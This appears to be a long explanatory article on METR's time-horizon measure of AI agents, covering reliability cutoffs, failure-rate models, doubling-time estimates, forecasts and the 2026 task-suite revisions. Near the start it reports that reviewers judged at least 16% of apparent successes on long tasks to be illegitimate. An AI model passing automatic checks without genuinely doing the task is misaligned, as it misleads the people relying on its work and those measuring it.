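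Whether 50% is good enough also depends on how easily a person can check the agent's work. Suppose a job would take a person two hours. If checking takes ten minutes, they save 1 hour 50 minutes when the agent succeeds and lose ten minutes when it fails, an average saving of 50 minutes. If checking takes an hour, they save nothing on average. If they can't check at all and a mistake would be expensive, even the 80% horizon is too long to rely on, because the agent still fails one in five tasks of that length.

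An automatic test isn't always enough to confirm that a model succeeded at a task. According to Metavert, METR reported in May 2026 that reviewers had judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

### Ord's half-life model

Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% horizon, h, is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and the chance of completing a task of length t is:

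p = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. To find the horizon for any success rate p, solve for t:

t = h × log p / log(1/2)

For 80%, log 0.8 / log 0.5 is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. As a check, three tasks of that length in a row have a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% chance of success. For 99%, the fraction is 0.0145, or about 1/69. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

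Ord suggested that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and that an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task. That would mean agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes. It would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at the same pace, because halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every cutoff.

Ord drew his curves over METR's, and both sets seemed to fit the results about equally well, although his curves have one adjustable number per agent and METR's have two. He didn't test the fit formally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon rather than a third, which he considered within the margin of error.

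The two approaches give nearly the same results at 50%, but the results diverge quickly as the cutoff rises. The table shows what each implies for an agent with a 12-hour horizon. A slope of 0.6 is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.82 is roughly the shared slope that METR's figures imply.

| Required success rate | Half-life model | Logistic curve, slope 0.82 | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 |
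|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 49 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 20 seconds |

At 99% reliability, the half-life model gives a horizon about 30 times as long as the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. On tasks longer than the 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts a lower success rate than the logistic curve. For a 48-hour task, it predicts 6%, compared with 30% on the logistic curve.

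People's results didn't fit a constant failure rate even in 2025. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord wrote that a constant rate would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but the correct figure is only 0.4%, because 12 hours is eight half-lives. He thought people might be better at correcting their errors, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

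### Do failure rates fall during a task?

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate. He explained why in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where "hazard rate" means the chance of failing in the next moment for an agent that hasn't failed yet. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, which add one number, k, to Ord's formula:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer AI models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but similar values of k.

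Ord concluded that agents do better than his model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon and worse on shorter ones. He had expected Claude Opus 4.5's k to be closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. Its k was similar to that of other agents, which puzzled him, though he thought the data on any one AI model might be too noisy to explain.

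Hamilton also compared the Weibull curves with METR's logistic ones, which fitted slightly better. Ord reports that the Weibull fits gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic estimate. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible in advance, but he accepted that the data couldn't show which curve was right and that 99% horizons were therefore deeply uncertain.

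### What final results can't identify

Zhao showed in November 2026 that the Weibull fits don't establish a falling failure rate either. A curve fitted to METR's results averages over different tasks, so it can flatten as if the failure rate were falling even when the rate is constant within every task.

For example, suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes:

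| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

With a single half-life, a 55% success rate at one hour would fall to 30% at two hours and 9% at four. The average falls more slowly because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. The agent does not become more reliable as it works on any task in the example, although the last column alone would suggest that it does. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

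Zhao proved that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks with constant failure rates, and also from tasks on which the rate rises. The slope is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for all six recent models in Metavert's figures. Their curves therefore can't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work. Ord's constant rate could still hold for single tasks, even though one half-life per agent doesn't describe the average well.

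Repeated runs show how much tasks of the same length differ. If an agent's runs on each task nearly always agree, much of the flattening comes from differences between tasks. Zhao used repeated runs to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For nine of the ten strongest AI models in TH1.1, the main analysis pointed to a rising rate. None of the ten showed this result when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, so it may depend on METR's estimates of human time.

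The reanalysis also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which METR's data can't fully test. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where each step uses the previous answer. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of 24 steps eight times each, and did the same for longer versions with 24 more steps added to the end. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short chains but 573 of 800 on the long ones.

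A second AI model, gpt-oss-20b, did the same with chains of 48 and 96 steps, and its success rate on the shared steps fell by 31.5 percentage points. In both models, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop.

So a task's early steps can become harder just because the task is longer. METR's published results can't separate this effect from a failure rate that rises as the agent works. They record only whether a run succeeded in the end, and each task has only one length. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and writing tasks of different lengths that begin the same way. The experiment covered only two small AI models and one kind of puzzle, so agents doing software work may behave differently.

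When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate answer, its error rate fell back to about its level on short chains. This suggests that a user could delegate a long job by splitting it in the same way, but they would have to check the work at each break.

### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

METR gives several reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Such short tasks are harder to write, and it is harder to time people doing them. The results would also be more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks.

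To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, METR would need about 300 independent successes with no failures, all on tasks of similar length. TH1.1 has 228 tasks of all lengths, and repeating a task adds little evidence because the results usually agree. If one task in a hundred were faulty, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. METR's own employees, whose attempts helped set the scale, would also miss the 99% cutoff on the SWAA tasks, which take a few seconds, because they succeeded in only 95% of their attempts.

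*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, raises the objection that a 50% horizon may be irrelevant to the many jobs that need high reliability. It responds with METR's 80% chart, where the growth looks similar. This fairly answers the claim that progress exists only at 50%, but 80% is still far too low for work that nobody checks. Companies' internal data may point to even shorter horizons, since Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that 80% estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's own figure.

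METR expects horizons at higher cutoffs to follow a similar trend, because those at 50% and 80% do. If so, requiring higher reliability delays the date at which agents can do a given task but doesn't slow the growth of horizons. With the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days and the shared slope, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about ten months after the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon would reach it a little over two years after the 50% horizon under Ord's half-life model, and about four years after on the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. These delays assume that the curve keeps its shape as agents improve, and nobody has measured that shape near 99%.

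## The doubling time and what it depends on

Forecasts based on METR's chart depend much more on the slope of the trend than on any one model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, whose horizon of 39 minutes was eight doublings short of a working month (167 hours). At 218 days per doubling, the best models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, this would take one more doubling, or another 0.6 years. If each doubling took twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

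### How METR fits the line

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the best models' horizons:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

With dates in years, b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/b years. METR chooses a and b by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Because the scale is logarithmic, a horizon at twice the fitted value for its date adds as much to this sum as one at half the fitted value. Every model has equal weight, although METR knows some horizons much more precisely than others. Kwa and colleagues tried a weighted fit in 2025, and the slope hardly changed.

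METR calculates the uncertainty in the doubling time by repeating the fit on 10,000 bootstrapped sets of horizons. The first version of the paper gave a doubling time of 212 days, and the later version gives 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

That interval is narrow compared with those for single models, because errors that the models share shift the whole trend line without changing its slope much. But the bootstrap resamples only tasks and runs, so it doesn't show how the slope would change with other models or a different first year. The choice of first year affects the slope more than anything the interval covers.

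### From doubling times to yearly growth

If horizons double every D months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/D) a year. A doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, means 1.7 doublings and 3.3-fold growth a year. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, which means 3.3 doublings and tenfold growth a year.

Their interval for the doubling time runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months. The ends differ by a factor of 2.3, but the difference compounds. Horizons would grow 52-fold in a year at the shorter doubling time and 5.5-fold at the longer one. After two years, the faster rate would give horizons about 90 times as long as the slower one.

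### Which models count

METR fits the line only to frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a model is included if it scored strictly higher than every earlier release. In January 2026, that left 17 of the 33 models with estimates on TH1.0 and 11 of the 14 on TH1.1.

Under this rule, a model whose horizon METR overestimates is more likely to be included in the trend line, and its high estimate can then exclude later models. For example, once Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimate of 12 hours, the rule excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro at 6.4 hours and GPT-5.4 at 5.7. Overestimates of equal size at all dates would only raise the line, but the newest horizons are the least certain, so the rule probably makes the slope slightly too steep.

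METR also warns on its results page that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent ones it hasn't measured. If one of these was the first to reach a given time horizon, the chart shows that horizon being reached later than it was.

Dating the models involves some judgment. METR uses the day a company first announced a model. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested the replacements that OpenAI described as equivalent and plotted them at the original dates. Kwa and colleagues also tried using estimated training dates and found that their results largely held.

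Epoch AI checked whether the selection rule affected its conclusions about acceleration and found that they stayed the same. It tried using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also converted the records into daily values, in one case by drawing straight lines between successive records, so that companies couldn't seem to make faster progress just by releasing models more often.

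### How much the estimate moves

The table compares doubling times across task suites, starting dates and success rates. The TH1.0 and TH1.1 estimates labelled January 2026 come from METR's announcement of TH1.1.

| Suite and models | Cutoff | Doubling time (interval, where published) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0, models since 2019 (first version of the paper) | 50% | 212 days | 3.3× |
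| TH1.0, models since 2019 (later version) | 50% | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4× |
| TH1.0, models since 2019 (later version) | 80% | 204 days | 3.5× |
| TH1.0 without SWAA, models since 2023 (later version) | 50% | 172 days | 4.4× |
| TH1.0, models since 2019 (January 2026) | 50% | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6× |
| TH1.0, models since 2023 (January 2026) | 50% | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6× |
| TH1.0, models since 2024 (January 2026) | 50% | 109 days | 10× |
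| TH1.1, models since 2019 (January 2026) | 50% | 196 days | 3.6× |
| TH1.1, models since 2023 (January 2026) | 50% | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| TH1.1, models since 2024 (January 2026) | 50% | 89 days | 17× |
| TH2, public models (November 2026) | 50% | 3.6 months (2.1–4.9) | 10× |

Any trend line that starts in 2019 gives a doubling time of between six and a half and seven months, whatever the cutoff. Starting in 2024 instead cuts the doubling time by almost half on TH1.0 and by more than half on TH1.1.

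Starting the trend in 2024 makes it faster, because horizons barely grew in 2023. On TH1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in its March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes in its November 2023 version. Neither start year is wrong, but a trend that starts in 2024 leaves out those eight months and so measures the pace after a pause.

METR ran into this problem before it published anything. Its exploratory work covered nine models from 2023 and 2024, tested only on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Time horizons doubled about every six months across all nine models, but about every three months across the 2024 models alone. Kwa and colleagues decided that no forecast from such data would be robust. This was partly why they wrote the SWAA tasks, which let them fit the trend over a longer period.

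### The earliest and newest models

The longer line's slope is especially sensitive to the earliest models, which is a weakness of its own. In a least-squares fit, points further from the average date have more influence on the slope. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, while most of the other frontier models in the paper came out in 2023 or later. By a rough calculation from the release dates, doubling GPT-2's horizon from two seconds to four would lengthen the overall doubling time by about two weeks, while doubling o3's would shorten it by less than a week.

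The seven-month doubling time depends heavily on how well two old models did at choosing files and completing single words of code. METR couldn't run GPT-2 on the longer tasks because the model can't take in enough text for the scaffold. It gave GPT-2 a score of zero on all of them because the much stronger GPT-3 also scored zero. Removing those assumed zeros has a negligible effect.

Kwa and colleagues checked how much the early models influenced the trend by leaving them out, along with all the SWAA tasks. The resulting line, extended backwards from 2023, matched the measured history within the margin of error. This is reassuring about the early points, but the margin was wide enough to include doubling times of both 172 and 207 days.

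The newest models have the most influence on a trend line that starts in 2023 or 2024, and their horizons are the least certain. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for example, the horizon doubled in about two months. If Opus 4.6's horizon were at the lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, it would be barely longer than Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours. At the upper end, 66 hours, the horizon would have doubled about every three weeks.

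Averaging over many models reduces this problem, and ErnestScribbler found that doubling times were much steadier than individual time horizons. But recalculating the trend after each release still produces large swings, mostly from noise.

### Exponential, linear or something steeper

Kwa and colleagues compared exponential growth with two other shapes.

Linear growth, which would add the same number of minutes each year, doesn't come close to fitting the measured horizons. The best horizon grew by less than nine minutes in the nearly five years from GPT-2 to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, then by about 100 minutes in the 17 months to o3.

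A hyperbolic curve, which grows faster and faster until it reaches infinity on a particular date, also fitted poorly in 2025. The exponential curve needed only two numbers to be estimated and had an R² of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit.

METR rejects the logistic curve, in which growth eventually levels off, because its early part looks just like an exponential. Until growth visibly slows, tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. Kwa and colleagues also considered a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises. It includes the exponential as a special case, so it can fit the data at least as well, but with only 12 frontier models they expected the extra flexibility to capture mostly noise.

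A high R² doesn't rule out a bend in the trend, however. Horizons had grown by a factor of more than 3,000 since GPT-2, and almost any steadily rising curve over such a range lies close to some straight line. With TH1.1, METR again got a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, but the fit was slightly worse because the estimates for GPT-4 had fallen and those for recent models had risen. TH1.1 has no results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR reused the earlier estimates for those models.

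Two straight segments fit those numbers better than one. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-4 in November 2023, the horizon rose from two seconds to 3.6 minutes, doubling every eight and a half months. From there to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it rose to 320 minutes, doubling every four months or slightly less. The 196-day figure averages the two periods, so it is too short for the first and too long for the second.

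There is also a theoretical reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually. An AI that could do half of the tasks human experts can do, at any task length, would have an infinite 50% horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time.

Cotra suggests this could begin if agents can divide large projects among themselves. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and one that takes years nearly always consists of smaller projects. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers, splitting a project of any size into pieces for others to complete. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since planning a six-month project so precisely that nobody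 needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large share of software projects, and horizons would then lengthen much faster than the agents' underlying ability.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The original paper already had signs of a faster recent trend. The horizon of o3, released in April 2025, was well above the long-run line, and so large a gap would be very unlikely if o3 had followed the trend (p = 0.006). But Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and recommended a formal test for a change in slope once there was more data.

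In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a broader test using four measures of AI ability: the logarithm of METR's horizons on TH1.1, the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which for METR's data means steady exponential growth. Others included a line with one bend at the best-fitting date, a quadratic, a hyperbola, and two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, such as o1, write out long chains of working before they answer.

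A curve with more adjustable parameters always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For METR's data, it began with the AI models available in January 2024, fitted each curve and measured the error in its predictions for the next six months. It then added one more model and repeated the process. It also removed observations one at a time to check whether the ranking of the curves depended on any single one.

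On three of the four measures, including METR's, a single straight line forecast worse than accelerating curves. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best across those three. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate.

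WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have trained them for. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration might have missed a change.

There is therefore good evidence that progress has been faster since about 2024, at least in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The evidence that reasoning models caused a distinct break is weaker. Epoch AI already knew when those models had appeared when it chose to separate them from the others, and a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known this. Separating them explains past progress well but can't be used to predict when the pace will next change.

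The units of METR's chart may also have exaggerated the change. During 2024 the best models passed through most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length. By December o1 had passed it, with a horizon of 39 minutes. If SWAA and HCAST measure different kinds of skill, as Lewis suggests, that could also make the earlier trend look too slow.

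Neither effect accounts for the faster growth that followed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025, are both beyond that range and long past the SWAA tasks, yet the doubling time between them was slightly less than four months. An estimate from two models is rough, but this one is much closer to the recent trend than to seven months.

### What could explain the faster pace

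Kwa and colleagues' main candidate was reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt many tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour led to success. From 2024, companies used it to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. Reinforcement learning may use computing power more efficiently than the earlier stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, so it could keep horizons growing faster than before. The gain could also be a one-time effect, after which growth would slow again.

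Companies also began to spend more on running models to let them reason longer before answering. Training and running costs can't grow indefinitely. The computing power used to train the leading models had already increased at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and Kwa and colleagues doubted that the industry could repeat such an increase many times within five years. They expected limits on computing power to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but thought better algorithms would partly compensate.

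Nobody has separated the effects of these causes. Epoch AI points out that more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, often in the same models.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, from early 2026, argues that the speed-up can't have come only from faster growth in computing power. Computing power and time horizons had both previously grown three- to fourfold a year. Horizons then began growing about tenfold a year, but computing costs didn't rise any faster. The post attributes much of this to reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small fraction of a company's computing power and so could expand quickly. That expansion would have to slow once reinforcement learning used a large share.

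A third possible cause is the use of AI to automate AI research. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of this research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time from there to a one-month horizon. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, according to Kinniment and colleagues.

That same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening at one company. METR judged that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, report that METR guessed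 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. They also revised their own forecasts sharply, and all of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

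The horizon trend doesn't yet show a second speed-up of that size. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 131 days it reported in January for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024. Both findings can be right, because the assessment covers recent work inside one company and the horizon trend covers public models. A straight line fitted to the trend also responds slowly to a change in the last few points.

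### Forecasts and results

Time horizons have grown faster than the original trend predicted. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. Counting back from that date at 207 days per doubling gives a horizon of about six and a half hours in November 2026. METR's figure of 27 hours is about four times as long, which puts the best models roughly 14 months ahead of the trend. The faster 2024–2025 trend looks much more accurate so far. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if it continued, there would be about an even chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027.

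Some people expected even faster growth in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for horizons of eight hours by August, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

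Greenblatt's doubling time of 135 days held up well. GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1, and at Greenblatt's rate the best horizon would have grown from there to 12 hours around the end of March 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in early February, about two months early. METR's correction for noise in the human times shortens Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, which puts it about a month behind that rate instead.

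In a rough poll in late 2025, METR staff forecast the time horizon at the end of 2026. The longest published horizon at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes. Twelve people gave an average chance of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average chance of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, doubling every seven months would have given about ten hours, and doubling every four months about 27 hours, so most of them expected the faster trend.

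METR's estimates passed 16 hours in May 2026, when an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours, and the November estimate of 27 hours is still below 32. As of early December, the staff had been right on both counts. The comparison is loose because they were forecasting something like the existing measure, while the 27-hour estimate comes from new, harder tasks. They had also given only about a 60% chance that METR would have a comparable number to report.

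Cotra's forecasts show how misleading a single new result can be. In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. After METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Public models were at 27 hours in November, so her January forecast looks much better than the revised one. The higher guess isn't strictly refuted, because she had doubted that METR could write tasks long enough to measure horizons at the end of the year, but results from METR's longer tasks don't support it.

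The new suite also makes it easy to miscalculate the doubling time, because estimates from different suites shouldn't be combined into one trend unless METR has measured the same models on both. February's estimate of 12 hours comes from TH1.1, on which METR thinks it overestimated the strongest models, while November's estimate of 27 hours comes from TH2. Combining the two gives a doubling time of nearly eight months, far longer than METR's 3.6 months.

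The early-2026 forum post estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.5 months. It predicted that growth would begin to slow during 2026 and return to seven months per doubling in 2027. In November, METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost the same as the post's figure, and even the upper end of its interval, 4.9 months, was well below seven. The slowdown may still come in 2027, but it hadn't appeared in METR's trend by the end of 2026.

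Kinniment and colleagues' naive projection of the trend reaches 200 hours by July 2027. Growing from 27 to 200 hours takes just under three doublings, or ten and a half months, so the trend line must have been at about 27 hours in September 2026. From there, a doubling time of 2.1 months would bring 200 hours forward to March 2027, and one of 4.9 months would delay it until November. Either date would put a one-month horizon more than a year ahead of the original paper's central forecast.

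## How the task suite was revised and past models re-estimated

METR replaced its task suite twice in 2026, in January and November, because it needed longer tasks to keep up with the best models. A new suite changes the estimated horizons of older models, so METR has to retest some of them if it wants a single trend line for all models.

### The January 2026 revision

TH1.1 came out on 29 January 2026, ten months after the original results. METR got from 170 tasks to 228 like this:

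| | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Original suite (TH1.0) | 170 |
| Removed | 15 |
| Kept with a new definition | 27 |
| Kept with a new human time | 13 |
| Kept with both changed | 13 |
| Kept as they were | 102 |
| Added | 73 |
| Revised suite (TH1.1) | 228 |

All 73 added tasks come from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original paper, and they later passed its quality checks. The totals for each source imply that 13 of the removed tasks were from HCAST and two from RE-Bench. Fewer than half the tasks in TH1.1 are unchanged from the original suite.

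TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1.0. Half of the original 14 were RE-Bench tasks, which all have the same eight-hour limit, so the number of long tasks from HCAST rose from seven to 26. But METR had human timings for six of the original 14 and only five of the 31, so the lengths of the new long tasks are mostly estimates.

### Separating the new software from the new tasks

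In the same update METR moved its testing from Vivaria, which it had developed itself in 2023, to the open-source platform Inspect. If it had only compared the old tasks on Vivaria with the new tasks on Inspect, nobody could have told whether the tasks or the software had moved a model's horizon. METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks under both platforms, and three of the five on the new tasks under both. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes:

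| AI model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly moved under any combination of tasks and software. For o3, the tasks mattered more than the software, but how much more depends on which change comes first. Under Vivaria, the new tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 23%, and switching to Inspect then added 3%. On the old tasks, switching to Inspect shortened the horizon by 17%, and the new tasks then lengthened it by 53%.

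METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes. That fits the results for o3 but not for GPT-4o. Changing only the tasks lowered GPT-4o's horizon from about nine minutes to six, and so did changing only the software.

METR also compared the scores task by task. Average scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant for only three tasks, which chance alone could explain. METR attributed the imbalance to GPT-4o and o3, the two models that scored significantly better under Vivaria. It found no pattern in the tasks with the largest differences.

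Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon, by contrast, was 34% longer under Inspect, although the difference in its scores wasn't statistically significant. The whole revision changed o3's horizon by less than that.

### Old and new horizons

METR published both estimates for seven of the leading models. Horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| AI model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
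| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The seven models rank in the same order on both suites, but the ratios between their horizons change. The horizon of Opus 4.5 was about 54 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old suite and is 91 times on the new one, which is why the trend since 2023 became steeper. Opus 4.5 had twice the horizon of GPT-5 on the old suite, but has only one and a half times on the new one.

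METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The estimate for the November version of GPT-4 changed most, falling by 57% (a factor of 2.4), while GPT-5's rose by 55% (a factor of 1.6). This may be partly because, as Nguyen and Fithian found, success rates change little with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small change in success rate there can greatly change the estimated horizon.

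METR says the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. One of the seven, 3.6 minutes for the November version of GPT-4, is below the old lower limit of 4.0. Agreement with the old intervals is also a weak test. As METR points out for the doubling time, the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many. Estimates from overlapping suites should be closer together than the intervals suggest.

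The larger suite greatly narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 but helped much less with the other models. GPT-5's interval is as wide as before relative to its horizon, and those of the two GPT-4 models are slightly wider. Most of the improvement was at the top of the range, where METR needed it.

These figures predate METR's correction of its regularization mistake in March 2026, after which Opus 4.5's horizon on TH1.1 was 293 minutes.

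### Models that METR didn't rerun

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the original suite. Companies had withdrawn some of the rest. Others were far behind the best models at release, so re-estimating them would hardly have affected the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

METR ran o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI retired the models, but their TH1.1 estimates come from runs on Vivaria, the old software, rather than Inspect. The 35% fall in the estimate for the March version of GPT-4 therefore can't be due to Inspect. The estimate for the November version fell further, and if Inspect affected it as it did GPT-4o's, the change of software may explain some of the difference.

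METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the trend since 2019. This probably matters little for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because their horizons depend mostly on the very short SWAA tasks and METR added tasks only to HCAST. The GPT-3.5 estimate is more doubtful, because it depends partly on the HCAST tasks that METR revised. Those revisions lowered both GPT-4 estimates. If they would also have lowered GPT-3.5's, the trend since 2019 is slightly too shallow.

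The same difficulty will recur with every new suite. METR can't test a model on new tasks after the company has withdrawn it, so the early part of the chart has to come from older measurements.

### Saturation in 2026

After about three months, TH1.1 could no longer measure the time horizons of the best models. METR had warned when it announced TH1.1 that the suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Three weeks after the announcement, it published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

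A suite can saturate long before a model solves everything in it. Of the 19 long software tasks Cotra counted, Opus 4.6 never solved five and solved another ten only some of the time. Those few failures were much of METR's evidence about the model's limit, so a handful of different results would have given a very different horizon.

In April METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both had horizons of around six hours, which the suite could still measure, though imprecisely. On 8 May METR published a horizon of 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest task in the suite takes 30 hours, less than twice that horizon, so METR had very little data to check whether the model's success rate really fell to 50% at 17.4 hours.

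METR added no more horizons to its results page that summer. It doesn't give separate reasons for leaving out Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. It says it has limited capacity and tends to prioritise evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. It also publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. By then, it probably couldn't have made such an estimate for any model much stronger than Mythos Preview.

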